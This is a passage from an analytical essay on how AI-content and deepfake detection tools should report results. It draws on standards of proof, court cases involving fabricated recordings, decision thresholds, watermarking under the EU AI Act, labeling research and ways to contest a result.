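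The appropriate standard of proof also depends on how quickly a court can correct each mistake. An emergency order usually lasts only until a hearing where both sides can speak, often within a few weeks. A man forced out of his home by a cloned message can challenge it at that hearing, but an injury to a woman left unprotected may be permanent. A judge can therefore reasonably grant a short order based on a voicemail of doubtful authenticity, but require better evidence for an order that lasts years.

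### When the prosecution offers the recording

Blackstone's ratio implies that a tool used in criminal cases should hardly ever call a defendant's alibi video fake, but it doesn't justify the same reluctance about a prosecutor's footage of the crime.

| Who offers the recording | If the court rejects a genuine one | If the court accepts a fabricated one |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, as an alibi | An innocent person may go to prison | A guilty person may go free |
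| Prosecution, as proof of guilt | A guilty person may go free | An innocent person may go to prison |

If a prosecution depends entirely on one video, accepting a fake could convict an innocent person, which Blackstone thought ten times worse than letting a guilty person go free. The formula then gives a threshold of 1/11, so a court should refuse to rely on the video if there is more than about a 9% chance that it is fake. But a video just above that threshold is still about ten times as likely to be genuine as fake, so it would be wrong to report that it is fake. The formula is a way to choose an action, and a tool that presents that choice as a statement of fact can mislead people even when the action is right.

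American law applies the criminal standard of proof to each element of the crime, not to each exhibit, so jurors can become sure of an element by combining several pieces of evidence that are each open to some doubt. A video that is 80% likely to be genuine can properly help convict someone whose fingerprints and phone records also place him at the scene. Draft Rule 901(c) would require whichever side offers a credibly challenged item to prove its authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence, so a defendant's alibi video would face the same test as a prosecutor's footage. A single test is simpler for judges, but it does not account for the difference shown in the table.

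The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene, and compared this to planting contraband on a suspect. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), a man alleged that prosecutors had used AI-manipulated police body-camera footage to convict him. The federal court decided his claims on procedural grounds, so the case is not evidence that anyone altered the footage.

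### The informant in *Hernandez*

*United States v. Hernandez*, in the Western District of Texas, is much better evidence of the harm a missed fake can do. Hernandez is the confidential informant mentioned earlier whose false audiovisual evidence led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. According to researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the government asked the court to dismiss the case against that person and gave no explanation, and no judge ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The details emerged in open court only at Hernandez's sentencing on 21 January 2026.

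This case shows the problem with considering only false alarms. A tool that never called anything fake would never discredit an honest witness, but it would also have passed the informant's material. The fabrication implicated the person Blackstone's maxim is meant to protect. That person had no chance to object before the indictment, because a grand jury normally hears only from the prosecutor and needs only probable cause.

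Investigators could have checked this recording, which is a better response to a first doubt than calling it fake. Suppose asking an informant for the original phone without good reason does one-fiftieth as much harm as indicting an innocent person. By the same formula, prosecutors should ask for the phone if the chance that the recording is false exceeds about 2%. Federal judges also seem to accept that starting an inquiry should take less evidence than ending one. Of the 679 who described what they would require before looking into a deepfake claim, 42% named minimal evidence such as an affidavit, 35% wanted only a reasoned argument, and 3% wanted an expert.

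*Hernandez* is weaker support for AI detectors in particular, because a tool that looks for traces of AI would have found nothing if the informant had not used AI. Nobody knows how often such cases occur. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* infers from the case that the most consequential fabrications may never appear in court records.

### When "fake" means fraud

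A finding that a recording is fabricated often implies that the person who offered it lied. Many American states require clear and convincing evidence of fraud even in civil cases. Others, including California, require only a preponderance of the evidence, and the Supreme Court has accepted that lower standard for several federal fraud claims.

Courts also distinguish between excluding an item and punishing someone for it. In *Shepherd v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. required clear and convincing evidence of misconduct before a judge could end a case as a penalty, but only a preponderance of the evidence for narrower remedies, such as excluding tainted evidence. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court used the language of the higher standard when it found that the record established "clearly and convincingly"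 that a former government lawyer had knowingly submitted a brief containing fabricated quotations. He had used generative AI to draft the brief and had not checked the result.

The party who alleges tampering has the burden of proving it. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino asked a federal court to find that the casino and the police had used deepfake technology to make him appear to say things he hadn't said. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The casino's forensic analyst and a police systems administrator swore that the files were in their original form, and the judge watched the footage and saw no sign of alteration. The judge held that the man's personal belief did not prove tampering by a preponderance of the evidence.

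*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the Alameda County case mentioned at the start, had the opposite outcome. Ariel and Maridol Mendones asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide their suit without a trial. Two of their exhibits appeared to show a witness, Geri Haas, giving a statement. The judge suspected nine exhibits in all, held a hearing, and ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), she then ended the case because they had intentionally submitted false evidence. They had contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the final hearing.

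The judge gave reasons specific to each exhibit:

- In the two Haas videos, the mouth did not match the words and the picture looped. The accent and gestures also differed from those in a third video, which she accepted as real.
- In what was supposed to be a doorbell-camera photograph, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background.
- Two screenshots, supposedly from different messaging services, showed the same menu bar.

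The judge also gave a less convincing reason. Maridol Mendones admitted that someone had used AI in the videos but blamed Haas for supplying them. The judge disbelieved her because the file's metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus, which cannot run Apple's AI features. Michael Berman, a lawyer who writes about electronic evidence, compares this to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, in which an expert showed that the plaintiff's phone could not have displayed an emoji in her screenshot. But anyone could have made the Haas video on a computer and edited the metadata afterwards. The old phone rules out one innocent explanation, that its own software made Haas look robotic, but does not show who made the video.

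The passages of the order quoted by Berman, eDiscovery Today and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules do not name a standard of proof. California's evidence code sets a preponderance as the default, so that is the most likely standard. The choice of standard probably made no difference to the two Haas videos, because the evidence against them would have met a higher one. It might have mattered for the other suspect exhibits. The judge found three of those altered or AI-generated and left four undecided because the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them. She remained suspicious but did not base a finding of fraud on that suspicion. She also refused to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution, which she considered too severe and not remedial enough.

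A tool usually cannot tell who fabricated a file or who knew it was fake. If the woman's voicemail were a clone, a third person might have made it and sent it to her, and she could have believed it was real. People who read "fabricated" beside her name will seldom consider that she may have been deceived. A tool that reports fabrication as a fact should therefore meet something closer to the clear and convincing standard, even where a court could exclude the same item on a preponderance.

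### The acquittal in New Hampshire

New Hampshire's first prosecution under its deepfake law ended in September 2026, when a jury found Jaxen Cole not guilty of two felonies (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). The Laconia Daily Sun reported that prosecutors had accused him of creating, distributing and presenting a fake recording of a local police officer's voice.

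A criminal jury gives no reasons, so Cole's acquittal alone cannot support the reading in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026), which treats it as a sign of how hard it has become to prove that content is AI-generated. The statute, *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* (New Hampshire General Court), defines a deepfake as media in which someone's face, body or voice "has been digitally altered" to give a false impression. The prosecution also had to prove that Cole acted knowingly and for a purpose such as harassing the officer or damaging his reputation. Jurors might have doubted that the voice was fake, that Cole was responsible, or that he meant any harm. Even jurors who thought all of this was probably true should have acquitted him if they still had a reasonable doubt.

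An acquittal may reveal little about whether a recording is genuine, as an earlier case in the same county shows. Steven Kramer admitted commissioning robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the state's 2024 primary. A jury acquitted him on all charges, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). A detector test that used court verdicts as its answer key would wrongly count those calls as genuine.

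### Tribe's objection to numbers

In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued against using such formulas at trial. He feared that numerical evidence would overwhelm evidence that could not be quantified. A juror who hears that a detector gave a score of 97% may give too little weight to testimony from the sister who remembers receiving the voicemail that night, because nobody can quantify her honesty.

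Tribe also thought it wrong to tell jurors how much doubt they may ignore. By instructing them to convict at 95% certainty of guilt, the state would be telling the defendant that it was willing to imprison him despite what it considered a one-in-twenty chance that he was innocent. He believed that a trial also expresses respect for the accused, which a formula that counts only right and wrong outcomes leaves out.

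His second objection is much weaker against software than against juries. Jurors can discuss reasonable doubt without agreeing on a number, but a detector that labels clips must have a threshold. Even a developer who finds it distasteful to compare the two errors implicitly weighs them when setting that threshold, probably by accepting the default of 50%. The first objection applies fully to software, and it is a good reason not to show a detector's percentage to people who also have witnesses to consider.

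### Deterrence

Kaplan's formula gives a rule for sorting clips but treats the supply of clips as fixed. Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a standard of proof also changes how people behave. A more lenient standard deters more wrongdoers, but it also discourages innocent people from doing useful things that might get them into trouble. The best standard depends on how strongly each group reacts, and it need not match any of the three traditional standards.

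Honest people might stop submitting recordings if a tool often flagged genuine ones as fake, and forgers might submit more if it never flagged any. The second effect could reverse the result for the 10,000 clips. Where 30% are fake and a false alarm has an error cost of ten units, acting on the detector's flags gives a total of 3,800 units, with 3,500 from false alarms and 300 from missed fakes. Ignoring the flags gives 3,000. But if forgers learned that nobody was acting on the flags and the number of fakes rose by more than about 27%, ignoring the flags would have the higher error cost.

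Deterrence is a much weaker argument for using the flags where only 2% of clips are fake. Using them causes 4,920 units of loss and ignoring them causes 200, so ignoring them would have to increase the number of fakes about 25-fold to cause as much loss. Nobody has measured how forgers respond to detectors, but an effect of that size seems unlikely.

Judge Kolakowski ended the Mendones case partly to deter others, writing that doing so would show "zero tolerance" for deepfakes. In his memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra accepts that the risk of dismissal may deter many people, but he calls the Haas video from Mendones "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Punishing only the clumsiest forgers may mainly encourage others to use better software.

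### Why a bare statistic seems insufficient

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo where only 499 of the 1,000 spectators paid. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of a ticket. There is a 50.1% chance that the spectator did not pay, so the organiser has met the preponderance standard, yet almost everybody thinks he should lose. The same reasoning would let the organiser sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, including against the 499 who bought tickets.

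A tool that relies on base rates can do the same thing to recordings. If 95% of the clips posted about a riot are fake, the tool could call every one of them fake without opening the files, even at the 91% threshold. If the hypothetical detector then examines a shopkeeper's genuine video of looters and rates it clean, the odds that the video is fake are divided by 9.5, which still leaves a 67% chance that it is fake. With equal error costs, the tool would follow the formula and call the video fake, even though the only test run on it rated it clean.

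Capra raised a similar problem in reply to Edward Cheng, a law professor who thinks courts need no new rule because jurors will trust recordings less as fakes become common. Capra answered that a general level of trust applies equally to real and fabricated videos, so it cannot help a court tell them apart.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) offer an explanation that fits both examples. They argue that good evidence should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the facts had been different. The ticket count would have been almost the same whether or not this particular spectator had paid. They add that evidence without this sensitivity gives people no reason to behave well, since a spectator whom the organiser can sue either way gains nothing by buying a ticket. The shopkeeper would likewise gain nothing by keeping his original file.

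By this test, a detector's score is better than a bare statistic because it comes from the file itself, and the hypothetical detector would have cleared 95% of genuine clips. But that figure is an average, and a user who sees only the score cannot tell whether it applies to this clip. A detector that reacts to compression might have flagged the voicemail whether or not the husband left it. An article from The Legal Intelligencer, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also excerpts, criticizes tools for reporting scores such as 86% without accounting for such explanations.

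Courts accept some statistical evidence, such as DNA matches, so being statistical cannot be the problem by itself. A DNA analyst can say which markers matched and how rare they are, and another laboratory can repeat the test. The court's reasons in *Mendones* were open to challenge in a similar way. If the plaintiffs' doorbell camera did record people in colour against a grey background, they could have demonstrated the camera to the judge. The woman with the voicemail cannot challenge a score of 97% in this way until somebody tells her what in the recording produced it.

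## What an authenticity tool should report, and when it should withhold a verdict

The woman could challenge a result worded like this: "Version 4.2 tested a compressed copy of this voicemail and found unusually smooth pitch between seconds 6 and 9. It finds the same thing in about 15 of every 100 genuine voicemails sent through messaging apps. The original file would allow a better test." She could supply the original, or play older voicemails in which her former husband's voice sounds just as flat. A screenshot of that result would help him much less than one reading "97% AI-generated".

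The longer result gives her a reason she can dispute and an error rate for similar recordings, but no verdict. Most current tools report something between the shorter result and the longer one.

### How current tools word their results

Google illustrated its public SynthID Detector with a video of a raccoon eating a sandwich. The result reads "This media was made with Google AI" in the picture accompanying GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026). Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* explains that a real photograph edited with Google's software can carry the same watermark. The wording fits the raccoon video but would be too strong for such a photograph. Google DeepMind describes the raccoon result more accurately as "created or edited", because it covers both cases.

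OpenAI's wording has become more careful. The company opened a verification page for images in May 2026 and added audio in July. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) included a sample result confirming that OpenAI's tools had generated the image. An earlier help page described marked content as "generated by, or exported from, OpenAI tools". The current page describes it as "likely processed by an OpenAI tool" and includes a warning that the signal does not show how much of the content the tool generated or edited.

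| Tool | What it reports when it finds a signal | What it reports otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID check in Gemini | Google AI created or edited all or part of the item | Google AI did not create or edit it, or the result is unclear |
| OpenAI's verification page | An OpenAI tool likely processed the file | It found no OpenAI signal, and draws no conclusion |
| Content Credentials in Gemini | Who signed the record, the edit history and any use of AI | The record is invalid, if one exists but fails the check |

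OpenAI handles a missing signal better than Google does because it lists both innocent and guilty reasons for the absence, including stripped metadata, heavy compression, an older model and overly short audio. Google's "unclear" result is also useful because it includes a reason, such as an edit too small to carry a watermark.

The word "invalid" could mislead people about Content Credentials. A record may be invalid because someone tampered with the file, but Google also lists as causes unsupported versions of the standard and bugs in the app that made the file. An invalid record therefore cannot support a claim that the file is genuine, but it does not show that the file is fake.

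Developers can run OpenAI's checks from their own products. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that the service returns a separate result for each signal and no overall verdict. This is a good design, but a careless developer can still misreport the results. If a picture carries a signed record that another company's AI generated it, OpenAI's check returns "not_detected", because the record is not OpenAI's. An app that translated "not_detected" as "not AI" would contradict the file's own record.

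### What the EU's marking duties let a reader infer

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect that it was artificially generated or manipulated. Such a mark means that a particular company's AI probably processed the file, but it does not show that the content is false or that anyone meant to deceive.

This matters most for text. Mike Masnick, in a column in Techdirt's *Deepfakes stories*, notes that the EU's code of practice doesn't require marks on text that a model only translated or tidied up. Anthropic marks such text anyway. If an asylum seeker writes a truthful statement in his own language and has Claude translate it, the translation may carry a watermark. Masnick fears that people hostile to AI will use these marks to accuse anyone who has used it at all.

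A missing mark supports a much weaker inference, partly because some AI content is exempt from marking. The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. According to OpenAI, the code also exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, which would include most threatening text messages. The Act separately requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, but not when the use is personal and non-professional. That duty would therefore not apply to someone who cloned a voice at home to win a custody case, though they would break other laws.

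Detection also fails often even when the mark is there. In tests on the 24 official EU languages, OpenAI set its text detector to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. It then caught 69% of marked text in Spanish but only 42% in Romanian. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that ChatGPT produced the text by 69 in Spanish and 42 in Romanian. A negative result divides them by only 3.2 and 1.7. (OpenAI has since strengthened the watermark for the weakest languages.)

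People who want to deceive can also avoid marks. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, warns journalists that internet users have built tools that they claim remove SynthID watermarks. Suppose software can find a mark in 80% of all AI-generated pictures, but in only 10% of those made to deceive a court. Finding no mark would divide the odds that an ordinary picture is AI-generated by 5, but would divide the odds for a disputed exhibit by only about 1.1.

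The opposite mistake is to treat a missing provenance record as a sign of fakery. The Act does not require cameras to sign genuine recordings. If 5% of genuine phone clips and 1% of fakes carry a valid signed record, a missing record multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by only 1.04. As with other missing metadata, a tool should count the absence against a clip only if it has reason to expect a record.

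### "Fake", "needs checking" and "cannot tell"

Kaplan's formula compares only two actions, calling a clip fake and passing it. A tool can also recommend a check, such as asking for the original file. Let K be the burden of that check, and assume the check settles whether the clip is fake. As before, p is the probability that the clip is fake, C is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed fake.

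Calling the clip fake still has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and passing it has an expected loss of p × M. Checking has a loss of K whether or not the clip is fake, so it has the lowest expected loss when p is more than K / M and less than 1 − K / C.

If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed fake, and a check is half as bad as a missed fake, the tool should recommend a check when the probability that an item is fake is between 50% and 95%. Without the option to recommend a check, it would pass any item with a probability below 91%. Engineers call the option to withhold a verdict a reject option, and C. K. Chow worked out the theory for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

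The hypothetical detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it could raise the probability that a clip is fake above 95% only if that probability was already at least about 51%. The detector should almost never report "fake" based on its flag alone, but it could do so with other evidence, such as an earlier copy of the same footage without the looters.

A lower bar for "needs checking" burdens honest people. Among the 10,000 clips of which 2% are fake, the detector would flag 490 genuine clips for checking in order to catch 180 fakes. That is worthwhile if the tool can do the check itself with a web search, but not if each check means asking an assault victim to hand over her phone. Users may also read "needs checking" as a polite way of saying "fake". The tool should therefore recommend a check only when it has found something specific, and should name the least burdensome check that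 could settle the matter.

"Cannot tell" should mean that the test added little or no information. If a detector flags 30% of cloned voicemails after compression and 25% of genuine ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The tool should then report that the recording is too compressed to test, rather than that it "may be AI-generated", which is true of any recording.

A man filmed taking a bribe could post a "cannot tell" result and write that even the AI checker couldn't confirm the video. This is a serious objection to "cannot tell", because doubt alone can produce the liar's dividend. No experiment has compared the effect of "cannot tell" with that of "fake" or of no result at all. But a tool that guessed would sometimes give him "fake", which would help him more. The tool can limit the damage by putting the reason first, as in "This copy is too compressed to test, which is common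 for genuine videos sent by phone". It should not use "cannot tell" when it has run a useful test and found no sign of fakery. A clean result that divides the odds of a fake by 9.5 is worth reporting to a victim accused of lying.

Companies could also abuse the option to withhold a verdict by advertising excellent accuracy for a tool that answers only the easiest tenth of cases. Developers should publish how often their tools withhold a verdict, with separate rates for genuine and fabricated material and for material from cheap and expensive phones.

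### One clip in four uses

Suppose the shopkeeper who filmed looters breaking his window posts the clip online. It is genuine, but nobody else knows that. Everyone who sees it initially thinks there is a 10% chance it is fake. The hypothetical detector then wrongly flags it, which raises that probability to 67%. The costs in this table are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

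| Use | What happens if people treat the clip as fake | Harm of a false alarm compared with a missed fake | Treat as fake above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query to a chatbot | A cousin does not forward it | Equal | 50% |
| Newsroom check | An editor does not broadcast it | Half | 33% |
| Platform label | Every viewer sees "AI-generated" | 10 times | 91% |
| Court exhibit, as the only evidence against a looter | The jury disregards it | One-tenth | 9% |
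| Court exhibit, when deciding whether the shopkeeper forged it | The court finds that he fabricated evidence | 10 times | 91% |

**The private query.** At 67%, the cousin should not forward the clip yet. He can check it with little effort by looking for other footage of the street, and a chatbot that searches the web could do that for him. In July 2026, Google released a fix for one source of error, a fault that made Gemini repeat the first file's result for later files, according to Schenk (2026), in *Warning*.

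The cousin's answer may not stay private, though, because anyone can post a screenshot of it, as people did with Hive's score for Netanyahu's café video. Chatbots should therefore word every answer as if strangers will read it beside the name of the person who made the recording.

A news editor loses little by holding the clip for an hour because other footage of the riot exists, so even a 33% chance of a fake is enough to delay it. She can then phone the shopkeeper, ask for the original file and compare it with footage from a neighbour's camera. If what he supplies is 100 times as likely if the clip is genuine as if it is fabricated, the probability of a fake falls from 67% to 2%. "Needs checking" is the most useful result for her because she has the staff to check.

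A platform that applies a public label accuses the shopkeeper in front of everyone, so 67% is not nearly enough. But a high bar lets fakes spread. A web developer in the Philippines used Google's image generator to make a picture "for fun", and it drew more than a million views. He was shocked at how many people had shared it and added an "AI generated" note himself. RNZ (2025) reported the story and also mentioned a study in which seven AI models all failed to identify where photographs came from.

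Platforms can reduce this harm without lowering the bar for a label by having people review the clips likely to spread most widely. A review costs about the same for every clip, but a fake does more harm as more people see it. Suppose the cost of a review equals the harm a fake does in reaching 10,000 people. Reviewing a clip that is 67% likely to be fake is then worth the cost once the clip is likely to reach about 15,000. The platform could also stop recommending the clip to new viewers during the review, although that would hurt the shopkeeper if the review took days.

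In court, the same 67% chance that the clip is fake leaves far too much doubt to convict a looter on the clip alone, but it is far too little evidence to find that the shopkeeper forged it. A one-word verdict of "fake" or "real" would be wrong for one of these decisions, so the examiner should report the likelihood ratio and leave both decisions to the court.

A developer who sells one detector to all four users cannot choose a threshold that suits them all. The detector should report the strength of the evidence, and each organisation that acts on the report should set its own threshold. A chatbot could ask the user what depends on the answer.

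### What labels do to belief in genuine content

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the pictures were human-made and half AI-generated, and half of each kind illustrated a true claim. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. In the last group, the label was wrongly added to a third of the human-made pictures and missing from a third of the AI ones.

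| Picture | Claim | What changed when people saw labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people correctly rejected it |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer people believed it |
| Human-made | False | More people believed it |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true. As a result, labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The score on the study's measure of that ability, where 0 means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. For someone with no bias toward answering "true" or "false", that is a drop in accuracy from 59% to 58%. The overall drop barely reached statistical significance, but the evidence for the pattern in the table is much stronger.

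The main comparison found no clear effect of wrong labels on belief in human-made pictures, but this is weak evidence that such labels are harmless. The researchers compared average belief across six posts, only two of which were wrongly labeled, so a wrong label that cut belief by nine percentage points would have lowered the average by only three. They suggest that there were too few trials. They also cite an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart in which malicious misinformation labels made authentic content less credible. A false deepfake warning tested by Clark and Lewandowsky had a similar effect in one of two experiments.

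In research by Epstein and colleagues that the paper describes, people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead. An authenticity tool rarely has evidence of intent, so its labels should avoid both words. Altay and Gilardi found that people trusted headlines less if they carried an AI label, even when the headlines were true, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. A label that specified what AI had done might avoid some of this distrust.

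The best sample comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a random sample of 3,861 adults in Britain, half of whom saw an AI label on a news article. Those who saw it rated the article as less accurate, but the label had few wider effects. This fits the view that labels mainly change how people judge the labeled item.

When a platform puts warnings on only some posts, people find the others more credible, even after someone explains the policy to them. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews the evidence for it. The effect strengthens the objection to a high threshold for labeling, because every fake that falls below the threshold gains some credibility from the labels on others. A platform that labels very little should probably not present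 its labels as a general screening system.

If the aim is to stop people sharing falsehoods, an AI label may be the wrong choice. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a bare AI label hardly changed people's intentions to engage with them. But a warning that a post is misleading is a stronger accusation, and a detector cannot support it, so someone has to check the post's claims.

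### Reasons, error rates and forgers

John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, posted a photograph from a press event in which the writing on people's signs was garbled. Agency photographs of the same scene showed clear writing and a darker billboard. The party said it had edited the picture to brighten the billboard and insisted that the people were real, according to Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online*. A verdict of "AI-generated" would have suggested that the crowd was invented, whereas flagging the garbled signs would have directed readers to the altered part of the picture. They could then have resolved the remaining questions by comparing it with the agency photographs.

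A fluent reason can persuade people even if it had nothing to do with the verdict. A chatbot that has already labeled a picture fake can easily find an odd-looking hand to cite. Developers should test reasons as they test verdicts, by checking how often the cited feature appears in genuine material. If garbled signs also appear in many unedited phone photographs, the tool should report that or omit the reason.

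Published error rates need the same detail, as in "15% of genuine voicemails flagged after messaging-app compression". A false-alarm rate like this covers only genuine recordings, so a forger can learn very little from it about disguising a fake, though companies may object that publishing it helps forgers.

Unlimited access to the tool helps forgers far more. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and its errors are independent, someone who makes ten versions of a fake has a 65% chance that at least one will pass. In practice the versions would share many flaws, which would lower the figure, but the forger could also learn from each failure. OpenAI limits how often organisations can run its checks, partly to prevent misuse, and forbids repeated queries aimed at removing or evading a watermark. Gemini allows about ten image checks a day. These limits slow forgers down while barely affecting most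 honest users, and fact-checkers can apply to OpenAI for a higher limit.

An exact threshold is harder to publish safely, because a forger who knows it can tell when to stop adjusting a file. A court may still need it. A company could keep it from the public but disclose it to independent testers, and to the opposing expert under a court's confidentiality order.

### A way to contest the result

The woman never used the detector that flagged her voicemail. Most tools help only their users, although the person with the most to lose is often someone else. One focus group run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted an appeal system for creators who receive a wrong label. Other participants thought wrong labels on genuine pictures were less serious than missed fakes, because other images of the same event would expose the mistake. That may be true of a riot, but it doesn't help the woman, because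 nobody else recorded the voicemail.

A workable system could give each result a reference number linked to the file's hash, the tool's version and the date. The woman could look up the number, submit the original and have the company rerun the test. Anyone who looked up the number later would see the dispute and any correction. The company would not need to keep the recording itself. OpenAI, for instance, does not store the files people verify unless the law requires it.

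Forgers would appeal as well, so the company should change a result only if the appeal includes new evidence. The woman might reasonably refuse to send a threatening voicemail to a company that has just called it fake. Letting her run the test on her own phone would help. By contrast, only approved organisations can use OpenAI's text detector, so a student wrongly accused of using ChatGPT cannot run it, and a negative result would not prove much anyway.

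The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge decisions to remove their posts or make them less visible. It does not list labels that leave a post fully visible among the decisions users can challenge, so the shopkeeper might have no right to contest the words "AI-generated" above his video. The politicians who shared the five pictures that Google's detector flagged at least had Full Fact to investigate for them.

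### Where the comparison with courts fails

In court, each side has a reason to find the other's mistakes. Lawyers can question witnesses, who risk a perjury charge if they lie, and the judge can adjourn for a month while an expert examines a phone. A detector has only a file and a few seconds to analyze it. Users can crop a recording until the result changes without being punished, and the tool usually cannot detect that they have done so.

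Some legal rules therefore don't transfer to authenticity tools. Courts can admit doubtful recordings because a trial follows, and they can put the burden of proof on one party because that party is present and knows what it must prove. A tool shouldn't require proof from the shopkeeper, who may not know that the tool exists.

Even a low error rate can also produce many false accusations when a tool is widely used. People had used the verification feature in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, according to PPC Land. If one result in 10,000 had been a false alarm, there would have been 5,000 wrong accusations. The errors would probably be systematic. A detector that mistakes a certain phone's night mode for AI will flag its owners' night-mode photos every time, whereas a judge who is wrong about one grainy video may be right about the next.

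A tool's mistakes are easier to measure and correct than a jury's. Researchers can run the tool on 10,000 recordings they know to be genuine and count its mistakes, but nobody can retry 10,000 cases to measure a jury. And while an appeal corrects one judgment, developers can correct a fault everywhere the tool is used at once, as Google did with Gemini's repeated results.

The most basic difference between a court and a detector is that the court has to decide. At the end of a trial, the accused looter is either convicted or acquitted, and the jury applies the standard of proof to any doubt that remains. A detector can report "cannot tell" because the editor can hold the clip and the cousin can forward something else. A platform is closer to the court's position, because the shopkeeper's video will appear either with a label or without one, and viewers will draw conclusions either way.
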